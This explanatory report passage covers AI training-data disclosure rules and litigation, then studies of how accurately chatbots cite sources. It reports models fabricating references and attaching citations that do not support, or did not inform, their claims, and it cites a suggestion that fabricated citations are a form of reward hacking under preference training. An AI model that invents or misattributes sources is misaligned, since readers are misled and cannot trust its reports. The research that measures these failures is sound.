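The first Californian summaries from the large laboratories were mostly brief. OpenAI listed public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a single statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave more detail and tried to address every topic. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three was specific enough to change how companies train models.

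European summaries are easier to compare because they share a template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 metrics, each covering one point, such as whether the developer gives contact details. An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate. Important questions have more weight. A second evaluator checks the scores, and the researchers then combine them into two letter grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it.

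In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a similar file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. In response to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". (Phi-4 came out before the duty began, so its official summary isn't due until August 2027.)

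The AI Accountability Lab continues this work on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which by December listed 80 summaries and grades for 64 of them. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
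| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small developers that work in the open got the best grades, while the largest laboratories got mostly Cs and Ds. All eight graded summaries from Anthropic and all six from OpenAI got a D+ for usefulness.

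The researchers counted the template's optional questions as compulsory to reward developers who answer them, so a company can get a low grade without having broken the law. They also could not see the training data, so even a high grade doesn't prove that a summary is true. Some developers also have an easier task. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

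The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but whose summaries it could not find, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and fourteen models from Google. It may have missed some, because developers put summaries in different places, and the lab describes finding them as the hardest part of its work.

The number of known summaries rose from four to 80 in the same year that the Commission gained the power, on August 2, to fine developers for breaking this rule. This suggests that companies respond to the threat of a penalty, although the release of many new models must also have raised the number. The Commission first used its new powers that month, when it demanded information about security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Accountability Lab says the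 AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is also investigating the summaries.

### A falling transparency score

A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on 100 indicators that also cover computing power, testing and how people use the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

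Part of the fall in the average score comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

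But some companies did become less open. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and some stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two highest scores in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025. A company can also release a model's parameters without being open about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release models that anyone can download, but their average score was 30.

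IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find a European summary for four of IBM's Granite models. A company can evidently be open by one standard and fail another, so buyers can't easily rely on any single score.

### xAI's challenge to the Californian law

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. The complaint calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

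On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. A law regulating commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. xAI had questioned whether the information had any value to consumers, but Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model's training included medical data.

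xAI also argued that California was indirectly trying to influence the views its models express. Bernal found nothing in the law to suggest this. Some consumers might avoid a model because they think its training data are politically slanted, but Bernal considered that a legitimate way to choose a product.

The ruling was only a partial success for California. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, and accepted that further evidence might show the "limited utility" of such summaries for important decisions. The law's survival could therefore depend on evidence that the summaries are useful.

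xAI's arguments are in some tension, because a summary too general to help a customer seems unlikely to help a competitor much. They could both be true, since a rival's engineers might learn something from a list of sources that means nothing to an ordinary user. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account could show rivals which data to collect, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California answered that the company had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Bernal had similarly criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has published European summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, under rules that call for more detail about scraped websites.

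The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, has sided with California against xAI. It argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that provide accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 doesn't seem to place an undue burden on xAI (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the twelve topics in AB 2013 are a minimum. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers must still comply with the law. This appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so either ruling would leave the constitutional questions open.

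### What the American government asks of its suppliers

The federal government asks for documents when it buys AI, though it doesn't require public summaries. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not favoring what the order calls ideological dogmas.

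The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply these principles in a memorandum of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. At a minimum, an agency should obtain four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

An agency that wants more can ask about pretraining and post-training, the system prompt and the results of tests for bias.

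A vendor can meet the minimum without saying much about its training data, because a system card can take the place of a data card. The documents also go to the agency, which doesn't have to publish them. But a government buyer has more leverage than someone who reads a summary on a website, because it can refuse a contract or cancel one. The executive order also calls for contract terms that make a vendor pay to remove a model that breaks the rules. The guidance treats documents and test results as complementary, which is useful when the training data doesn't reveal a bias.

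Officials still have to decide what counts as slanted, though. Detailed documents could help them decide fairly, or help an administration punish a company whose models give answers it dislikes.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Supporters of disclosure often compare it to food labeling. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups describe AB 2013 as "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the xAI case. Shen and colleagues accept the comparison but find it less encouraging, because US food labels have not worked as well as people tend to assume. They describe three gaps in current rules on training data.

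The *specification gap* is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. To check whether a dataset represents a population, an auditor needs the whole dataset or a large random sample of it. The European and Californian summaries provide neither. A developer could truthfully report that its data consist mostly of English web pages, and a reader would still not know whether the data include any Nigerian English. The gap also affects privacy, because people who want to know whether a model was trained on their data need to search the dataset, and no current rule gives them that right.

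The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data are harder to check than vitamins, because a laboratory can analyze juice but nobody can work out how many documents a developer used by questioning its chatbot.

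A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books also gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, so it may prefer to risk a $2,500 penalty in California for not disclosing them. Individuals can do little to change this. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, they must show that the failure to disclose caused them a financial loss, and even then they can't collect civil penalties.

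The *impact gap* is the gap between disclosure and actual improvement. To close it, readers must first understand what is disclosed. Shen and colleagues cite American home loans, where borrowers receive about 50 disclosure forms, yet predatory lending continues. Readers also need an alternative, which they may not have if every capable model was trained on much the same web pages. Finally, companies must respond by improving their data, not just their wording. When American law required foods to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods began to list it, because companies faced little risk of punishment for declaring too much. Similarly, Google's California statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material protects Google but gives an author almost no information.

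Shen and colleagues largely agree with the view that these faults come from weak rules, which should be improved. They recommend that each rule have one clear purpose, a standard format, a single agency with enough money to enforce it, and penalties in proportion to the violation. They don't expect ordinary consumers to read the summaries, so they want rules that help journalists, academics and nonprofits interpret them, much as the AI Accountability Lab now does. They also point to Mexico, which seems to enforce its food labels more strictly.

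Better verification methods might also help. A developer could make a cryptographic commitment to a dataset before training, a kind of digital seal, and later prove that it trained only on that data. An author could plant a unique phrase on a website and test whether a model had learned it. Neither method is ready for routine use. Cryptographic checks are costly and can treat nearly identical texts as unrelated, and developers might filter out planted phrases.

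Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of datasets won't make companies accountable if the practices, standards and reasons behind their choices stay hidden. This seems right for bias. It would be more useful than a list to know how much text in each dialect a filter removed, who the raters were, and how the answers they preferred differed from those they rejected. Developers could publish most of this as numbers without releasing any of the text, but neither law requires it.

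The reply is most convincing about enforcement, since Europe's fines seem to have led developers to publish documents. It is less convincing about impact, because a hospital could not learn how a particular chatbot treats its patients from even an accurate and detailed summary.

### What documentation has changed

The best evidence that documentation changes what people do comes from a small experiment. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a machine-learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical faults. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud as they worked. Those with the datasheet opened and used it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

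Boyd's results support the idea that a datasheet prompts people to think about problems they might otherwise miss. But participants without one also noticed problems, and noticing a problem is only the first step toward fixing it. The participants did not build a finished product whose bias anyone could measure. The datasheet was also written to inform them and had not been approved by a company's lawyers.

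In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model cards on a larger scale. They found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a card, though most of the widely downloaded ones did. In the 32,111 cards they analyzed, developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a sparse one, and downloads of these models tended to rise afterward.

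This suggests that developers can gain users by explaining their models, which is mildly good news for documentation. It doesn't show whether the models became fairer or whether people chose fairer ones. A well-written card could even increase the use of a biased model by making it look more professional.

Outside inspection has had more visible effects, mostly on collections of images. In 2020, MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that researchers had used for over a decade, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that it contained pictures of people labeled with racist and misogynistic slurs. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of online images, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German nonprofit that published it, took the collection offline and released a cleaned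 version the following August, with 2,236 links removed.

In both cases, the inspectors could examine the data. A high-level summary would probably have described the images as coming from the public web, which was true and would not have caused concern. These cases are therefore better evidence for access to the data than for the summaries the law now requires. They also show an incentive for secrecy, because developers who publish their data risk public criticism that those who keep similar data secret avoid.

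Fixing a dataset doesn't fix the models already trained on it. A developer would have to retrain them or correct their behavior in some other way, and people may keep using old copies of the data.

### No direct evidence on bias in chatbots

No study appears to have shown that publishing a datasheet, a model card or a training-data summary reduced bias in a deployed chatbot. The European and Californian rules are too recent to have produced much evidence, but datasheets and model cards date from 2018, so supporters of voluntary documentation have had eight years to look for an effect.

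Bias can also fall without greater openness. In Gao and colleagues' hiring tests, the racial gap in OpenAI's models had nearly closed by 2026, although OpenAI's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. This suggests that public disclosure of training data isn't necessary for this kind of improvement. But one company and one kind of test can't show that disclosure is useless, and the gap might have closed faster if outsiders had known more about the data.

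Evidence is lacking partly because the effects of disclosure are hard to isolate. Large developers release much the same models everywhere, so researchers can't easily compare chatbots in places with and without a disclosure law. They could compare developers that publish detailed summaries with those that publish vague ones, but these companies also differ in size, money and the kinds of model they build. An experiment like Boyd's would be more informative if it continued until the participants had a working product. Researchers could give some teams a detailed record of a model's training data and other teams none, have each team adapt the model into a chatbot for the same task, and run the same counterfactual tests on the chatbots.

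## Whether citations support the statements they are attached to

There is far more evidence about citations than about dataset documentation because anyone can open a cited page and read it, while outsiders can't check a training-data summary without the data.

In the first large test, a 2023 study, Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four search engines that wrote their own replies. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). YouChat pulled the average recall down, with only 11.1% of its sentences fully supported, compared with between 58.7% and 68.7% for Bing Chat, NeevaAI and Perplexity. These systems are now more than three years old, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

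### 761,495 citations from ten models

In May 2026, Seo and colleagues published CITETRACE, a much larger dataset. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask about subjects such as law, medicine, programming and cooking. They put all 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They then downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each page with the sentences that cited it. This gave them 761,495 citations in five categories:

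- **Supported** (61.2%): the page makes the claim.
- **Amplified** (7.1%): the page makes the claim more cautiously or more narrowly.
- **Contradicted** (1.1%): the page says the opposite.
- **Misattributed** (6.1%): the page has related material, but not in the context the answer gives it.
- **Fabricated** (24.5%): the claim isn't on the page at all.

Seo and colleagues count the last two categories as failures, for a total of 30.6%. They describe these citations as distorting their sources, but in most cases the page doesn't contain the claim. (A "fabricated" claim here differs from a fabricated reference because the page is real.) Oddly, they don't count a citation as a failure when its page contradicts the claim, though this happens too rarely to change the total much. The stricter figure of 38.8%, which covers everything outside the first category, is better for a reader who expects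 the page to support the sentence as written.

The study scored source suitability separately, and 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable kind of source. On the five-point scale described earlier, a blog scores 1 for medicine but 4 for everyday subjects. The share of unsuitable citations was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% in other subjects, partly because the scale is stricter for the first three. However, panels of specialists largely agreed with the scores, and the models relied heavily on weak sources. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, and research papers supplied 8.8%.

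### Accurate citations of weak sources

Models that reported their sources accurately tended to choose less suitable sources. The table shows six of the ten models. "Misreported" combines the misattributed and fabricated categories. The last column also counts a third, rarer failure, in which a page's purpose conflicts with the question, such as when a model cites an advertisement to support a factual claim.

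| Model | Misreported | Unsuitable source | Citations per answer | Answers with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 5.3 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12.7 | 90% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 6.8 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.7 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 5.8 | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 9.0 | 96% |

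Official institutions accounted for 42% of GPT-5's citations, and blogs and social media for 5%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 13% and 32%. GPT-5's citations would therefore usually lead readers to a respectable page, but in more than two out of five cases the page would not support the answer.

The quality of the citations can be hard to guess from the answer. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it accurately in every citation. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs and misreported the page in 80% to 100% of their citations.

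The trade-off may be smaller than it looks, because two details of the method could have counted against GPT-5. The program kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so it would have missed a claim that appears late in a long government report. The researchers also extracted the citing sentences in different ways. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the relevant passage directly, but for the other three companies the researchers took the two sentences before the citation mark, one of which might have nothing to do with the source. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since Google's models misreported slightly more often than Perplexity's, but it makes the exact size of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku uncertain.

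### Companies matter more than models

Models from the same company had similar results. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, for example, differ by less than two points on both measures. Seo and colleagues calculate that differences between companies account for 96% of the variance in suitability and 88% of the variance in accuracy. They suspect that the companies' search systems are responsible, because these determine which pages a model can choose from.

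Those percentages describe differences between the ten models' averages. Among individual citations, the choice of model explains only about 9% of the variation in accuracy and about 4% of the variation in suitability, so every company has a mixture of good and bad citations. The comparison also can't separate the effects of a company's search system from those of its training methods, since both differ between companies.

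Accuracy seems easier to change than the choice of sources. Perplexity's reasoning model misreported 18.0% of its citations and its ordinary model 34.1%, but the two chose unsuitable sources about equally often. Reasoning made almost no difference for xAI's models. If search systems are responsible for the choice of sources, a company that wants its chatbot to cite fewer blogs will have to change what the search returns, not just train the model to write more carefully.

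### How many answers are affected

Even a low failure rate affects many answers, because each answer contains several citations. Claude Sonnet misreported 13.1% of its citations and averaged 12.7 per answer. If the errors fell at random, the share of its answers with at least one of them would be about

1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 = 83%

The actual share was 62.9%, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain answers. Counting unsuitable sources as well raises Claude Sonnet's total to the 90% in the table.

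Seo and colleagues say in their abstract that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but in their introduction they say up to 90%. The results for individual models support the higher figure. No users took part in the study, so both figures are percentages of answers that contain a misleading citation, not of users who encounter one.

The study has other limits. The researchers used one small model for all the judgments, although its judgments matched those of the majority of three human readers on about 90% of a 200-citation sample. They could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages, and forums were especially likely to block them, so they argue that their failure rates are lower bounds. That is plausible for suitability, although about a quarter of the missing pages were PDFs and office documents, which often contain official reports and research. It is harder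 to tell whether the missing pages would have raised or lowered the accuracy figures. All the questions were in English, and the researchers collected the answers within about two weeks.

### Medical answers

In 2025, Wu and colleagues found similar problems in medicine using SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether the sources a chatbot cites support its statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for responses are higher because one unsupported statement makes the whole response count as not fully supported.

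A patient who sees a working link might reasonably assume that the page supports the chatbot's claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, warns that a list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that.

### References written from memory

Without search, a chatbot has to produce references from what it learned in training. It may combine a real author, a likely title and a well-known journal into a work that doesn't exist.

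Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557 of them. A program looked up each one in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title match + 0.2 × author match + 0.2 × year match

Naser classed everything below 80 as hallucinated. By that standard, GPT-5-mini hallucinated 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated 56.8%.

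These figures overstate how often the models invented a work outright. About 58% of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it found 71 of them. Only 6% of the rejected references bore no resemblance to any indexed publication. With a cutoff of 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Garbled references are still a nuisance, but readers can often identify the intended paper.

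In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 40 areas of computer science and found a much wider range of invalid reference rates, from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. They counted a reference as invalid if they could find no work whose title was at least 90% similar.

One reason for the high rates may be that each prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, so a model that could produce only six real ones had to return too few or make some up. Naser's prompts allowed more freedom, and GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many references as most of the other models, which may partly explain why it did so well.

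Refusing to answer also reduces fabrication. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and fabricated a reference 10.2% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, but it fabricated a reference for 21.3% of the requests it did answer. The rate was 55.4% across all 26 models and still 35.3% across the five released in 2026.

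Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it got the list of authors wrong nearly half the time. Usually the first author was right and the coauthors were invented. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses. The test was somewhat harsh, because 50 of the 69 passages had originally been published with a fabricated reference, and there may be no paper that fully supports them. But adjusting for the mix of passages changed the results little.

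Chatbots cite recent publications least reliably. In Xu and colleagues' test, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. In Naser's test, asking for recent papers instead of foundational ones raised the rate of invalid references for all ten models. These results are consistent with the idea that models cite more accurately the papers mentioned most often in their training text.

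Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason chatbots invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that preference training may encourage fabrication, because raters reward answers that look well supported, and an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it. If so, developers would need both better search and raters who look up the references.

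Some invented references reach print. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security, and confirmed by hand that 604 contained at least one invalid reference. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Human mistakes account for some of the invalid references, including a few from before ChatGPT existed.

### References found by search

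Fabricated citations are less common when a chatbot searches the web, but they still occur. In the ten commercial systems that Rao and colleagues tested on one set of research questions, between 3% and 13% of the cited web addresses had probably never existed. Between 5% and 18% didn't work, including both these addresses and real pages that had since gone offline. Because the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, some of the addresses counted as invented may have been real.

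Deep research modes invented 10.7% of their addresses on average, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search. Most of that difference came from Google's deep research mode, which invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models appeared to be invented, which suggests that these models sometimes generated an address instead of copying one from the search results.

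These percentages aren't directly comparable with the rates for references from memory, because a web address and a full academic reference can be wrong in different ways. Xu and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by running their test with and without online search, and found that search had no consistent effect. This surprising result may be partly due to the task, since a model with access to search might not use it for each of 30 references.

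Models that can search also make many errors in the details of references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, the title and authors for each of 931 real papers and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, such as the year or the journal, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. If the models had simply copied what they found, fame should have mattered much less, so they were probably still relying on memory.

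### Ways to catch a bad reference

The simplest check is to look the reference up. When Rao and colleagues had three models correct their own answers with the link-checking program, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. The model must also act on the results, and GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

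Academic references can be corrected in much the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against publishers' records, which raised the share that were entirely correct from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revising worked better as a separate step after the search. When the models searched and revised in one step, they introduced errors into 4.8% of the details that had been right, compared with 0.8% when the steps were separate.

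Models are poor at judging whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave thirteen models 100 references each, half of them invalid, and the average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly every reference.

Asking several models for references and comparing their lists is more promising. In Naser's test, 16.5% of the titles that a single model produced matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% for two models, 91.8% for exactly three, and 95.6% for three or more. Real papers are mentioned in every model's training text, while invented titles tend to differ each time. For the same reason, a title that one model repeated in separate runs was much more likely to be real than one it produced only once.

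Naser calls this a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model, but that is too generous, because the 16.5% applies only to titles that no other model produced, and about 58% of all the references in the test were real. Comparing lists also throws out real papers that only one model lists, and it doesn't protect against an error that many people have copied. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for an image recognition paper in 16 published papers, and models trained on those papers could easily all produce it.

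Naser also trained a program to spot suspicious references from their wording alone. Fabricated references tend to list fewer authors, for instance, and "et al." appears in 5% of them, compared with 22% of real ones. Given one real and one fabricated reference, the program would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. The program is accurate enough to help decide which references to look up first, but not which ones to delete.

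All of these methods check whether a work exists or whether its details are right. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a newer tool, CiteTracer, that separates the question of whether a cited work exists from the question of whether it supports the statement.

### Citations attached after the fact

A citation can support its sentence and still be unfaithful if the cited page did not influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested for this by planting phrases from a model's answers in unrelated documents, and concluded that up to 57% of the model's citations were unfaithful.

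That figure comes from one open model and from documents that the researchers had altered to encourage unfaithful citations, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. They found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. Two were no more faithful than the model they started from, and the third was slightly less faithful. This makes sense, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whether or not the model used the page it cited.

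Research on models' internal workings is consistent with these results. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 study in which van Dort and Heuss found that a model can add a citation whether or not its statement came from the cited passage. Citations can also omit pages that contributed to the answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots' answers mix claims from cited pages, claims that match uncited search results, and claims that probably come from memory.

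Suppose a manager asks a chatbot whether a candidate with a two-year career gap is a risky hire. The chatbot answers yes because of associations it picked up in pretraining, then cites a recruitment blog that agrees. The blog supports the answer, so the citation passes a check for support. But if an auditor blames the blog and removes it from the search index, the chatbot will give the same advice with a different link. The citation is also weak evidence that the advice is sound, because a chatbot that searches only for pages that agree with it can find support for almost anything.

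### A test of a newer model

GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest commercial model in any of these studies. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked it about 225 facts that changed after its training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. They also tested Luna and six configurations of open models on a fixed set of search results.

In 53.6% of its live searches, Luna opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026, for example, the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

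Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer, which this report calls a failure of support. With the fixed search results, unfaithful citations affected 1.0% of Luna's answers and 9.4% of those from Qwen3-8B, the weakest model. In live searches, Luna's rate was 2.6%. Across all the models, the rate was 6.4% when they opened no page and 2.3% when they cited a page they had opened.

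Having the source page didn't always lead a model to the right answer. In one experiment, researchers gave three open models a note naming a footballer's old club, along with his current Wikipedia page, and the models sometimes answered with the old club. In some of these failures, measurements inside two of the models showed the new club ahead until the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer.

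Luna's rates are much lower than the 30.6% in CITETRACE, but they count a narrower kind of failure. Walters and colleagues counted only pages that contradicted the answer, which made up just 1.1% of citations in CITETRACE. Most failures in CITETRACE involved pages that didn't mention the claim at all. Luna's low rates therefore don't show that newer models have fixed this more common problem.

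## Whether cited answers are more accurate and whether readers check them

References can protect readers from false answers in two ways. The search behind the references may make the answer more accurate, which helps even readers who never open a link. If the answer is still wrong, readers can find the mistake by opening a link. The evidence that search improves accuracy is fairly good, at least for facts a model is unlikely to have memorized. The evidence that links help readers catch mistakes is weaker, because few people open them and many of those who do still miss the mistake.

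### The same model with and without search

The fairest way to measure the effect of search is to ask one model the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* are the percentages of false claims in the models' long answers. The table covers two of the three sets of questions, one asking for biographies and one about general concepts.

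| Model | Biographies, no search | Biographies, with search | Concepts, no search | Concepts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Search removed between 73% and 86% of the errors in biographies. It helped much less with concepts, where o4-mini made slightly more errors with search than without it. This makes sense because a model's training data includes thousands of web pages about a common concept but may mention a minor politician's birthplace only once or twice, and it can't cover an election held after training ended. Search helps when the page it finds is more reliable than the model's memory, which is usually the case for the minor politician but may not be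 for photosynthesis.

Better training can matter as much as search. GPT-5 thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 did with it on all three sets of questions. A newer chatbot without references might well give more accurate answers than an older one with them.

Chatbots also make a fair number of errors in ordinary use even when they can search the web. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were wrong on questions from real ChatGPT traffic, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% of o3's responses.

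The laboratories' 2026 system cards are less useful on this point. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, but its section on hallucinations did not compare results with and without search. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's factual knowledge only without search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of that part of Anthropic's system card, reports that the model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. It therefore got the remaining 27% wrong, which suggests that even a very strong model makes many errors that search might fix.

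One independent comparison measured user preference, which is related to accuracy but not the same. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In 544 contests on the general chat version of the site, users compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the same model without it. The researchers turned off citations so that they couldn't influence the votes. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and the rest were ties. But when users were looking up a fact, they clearly preferred the version with search.

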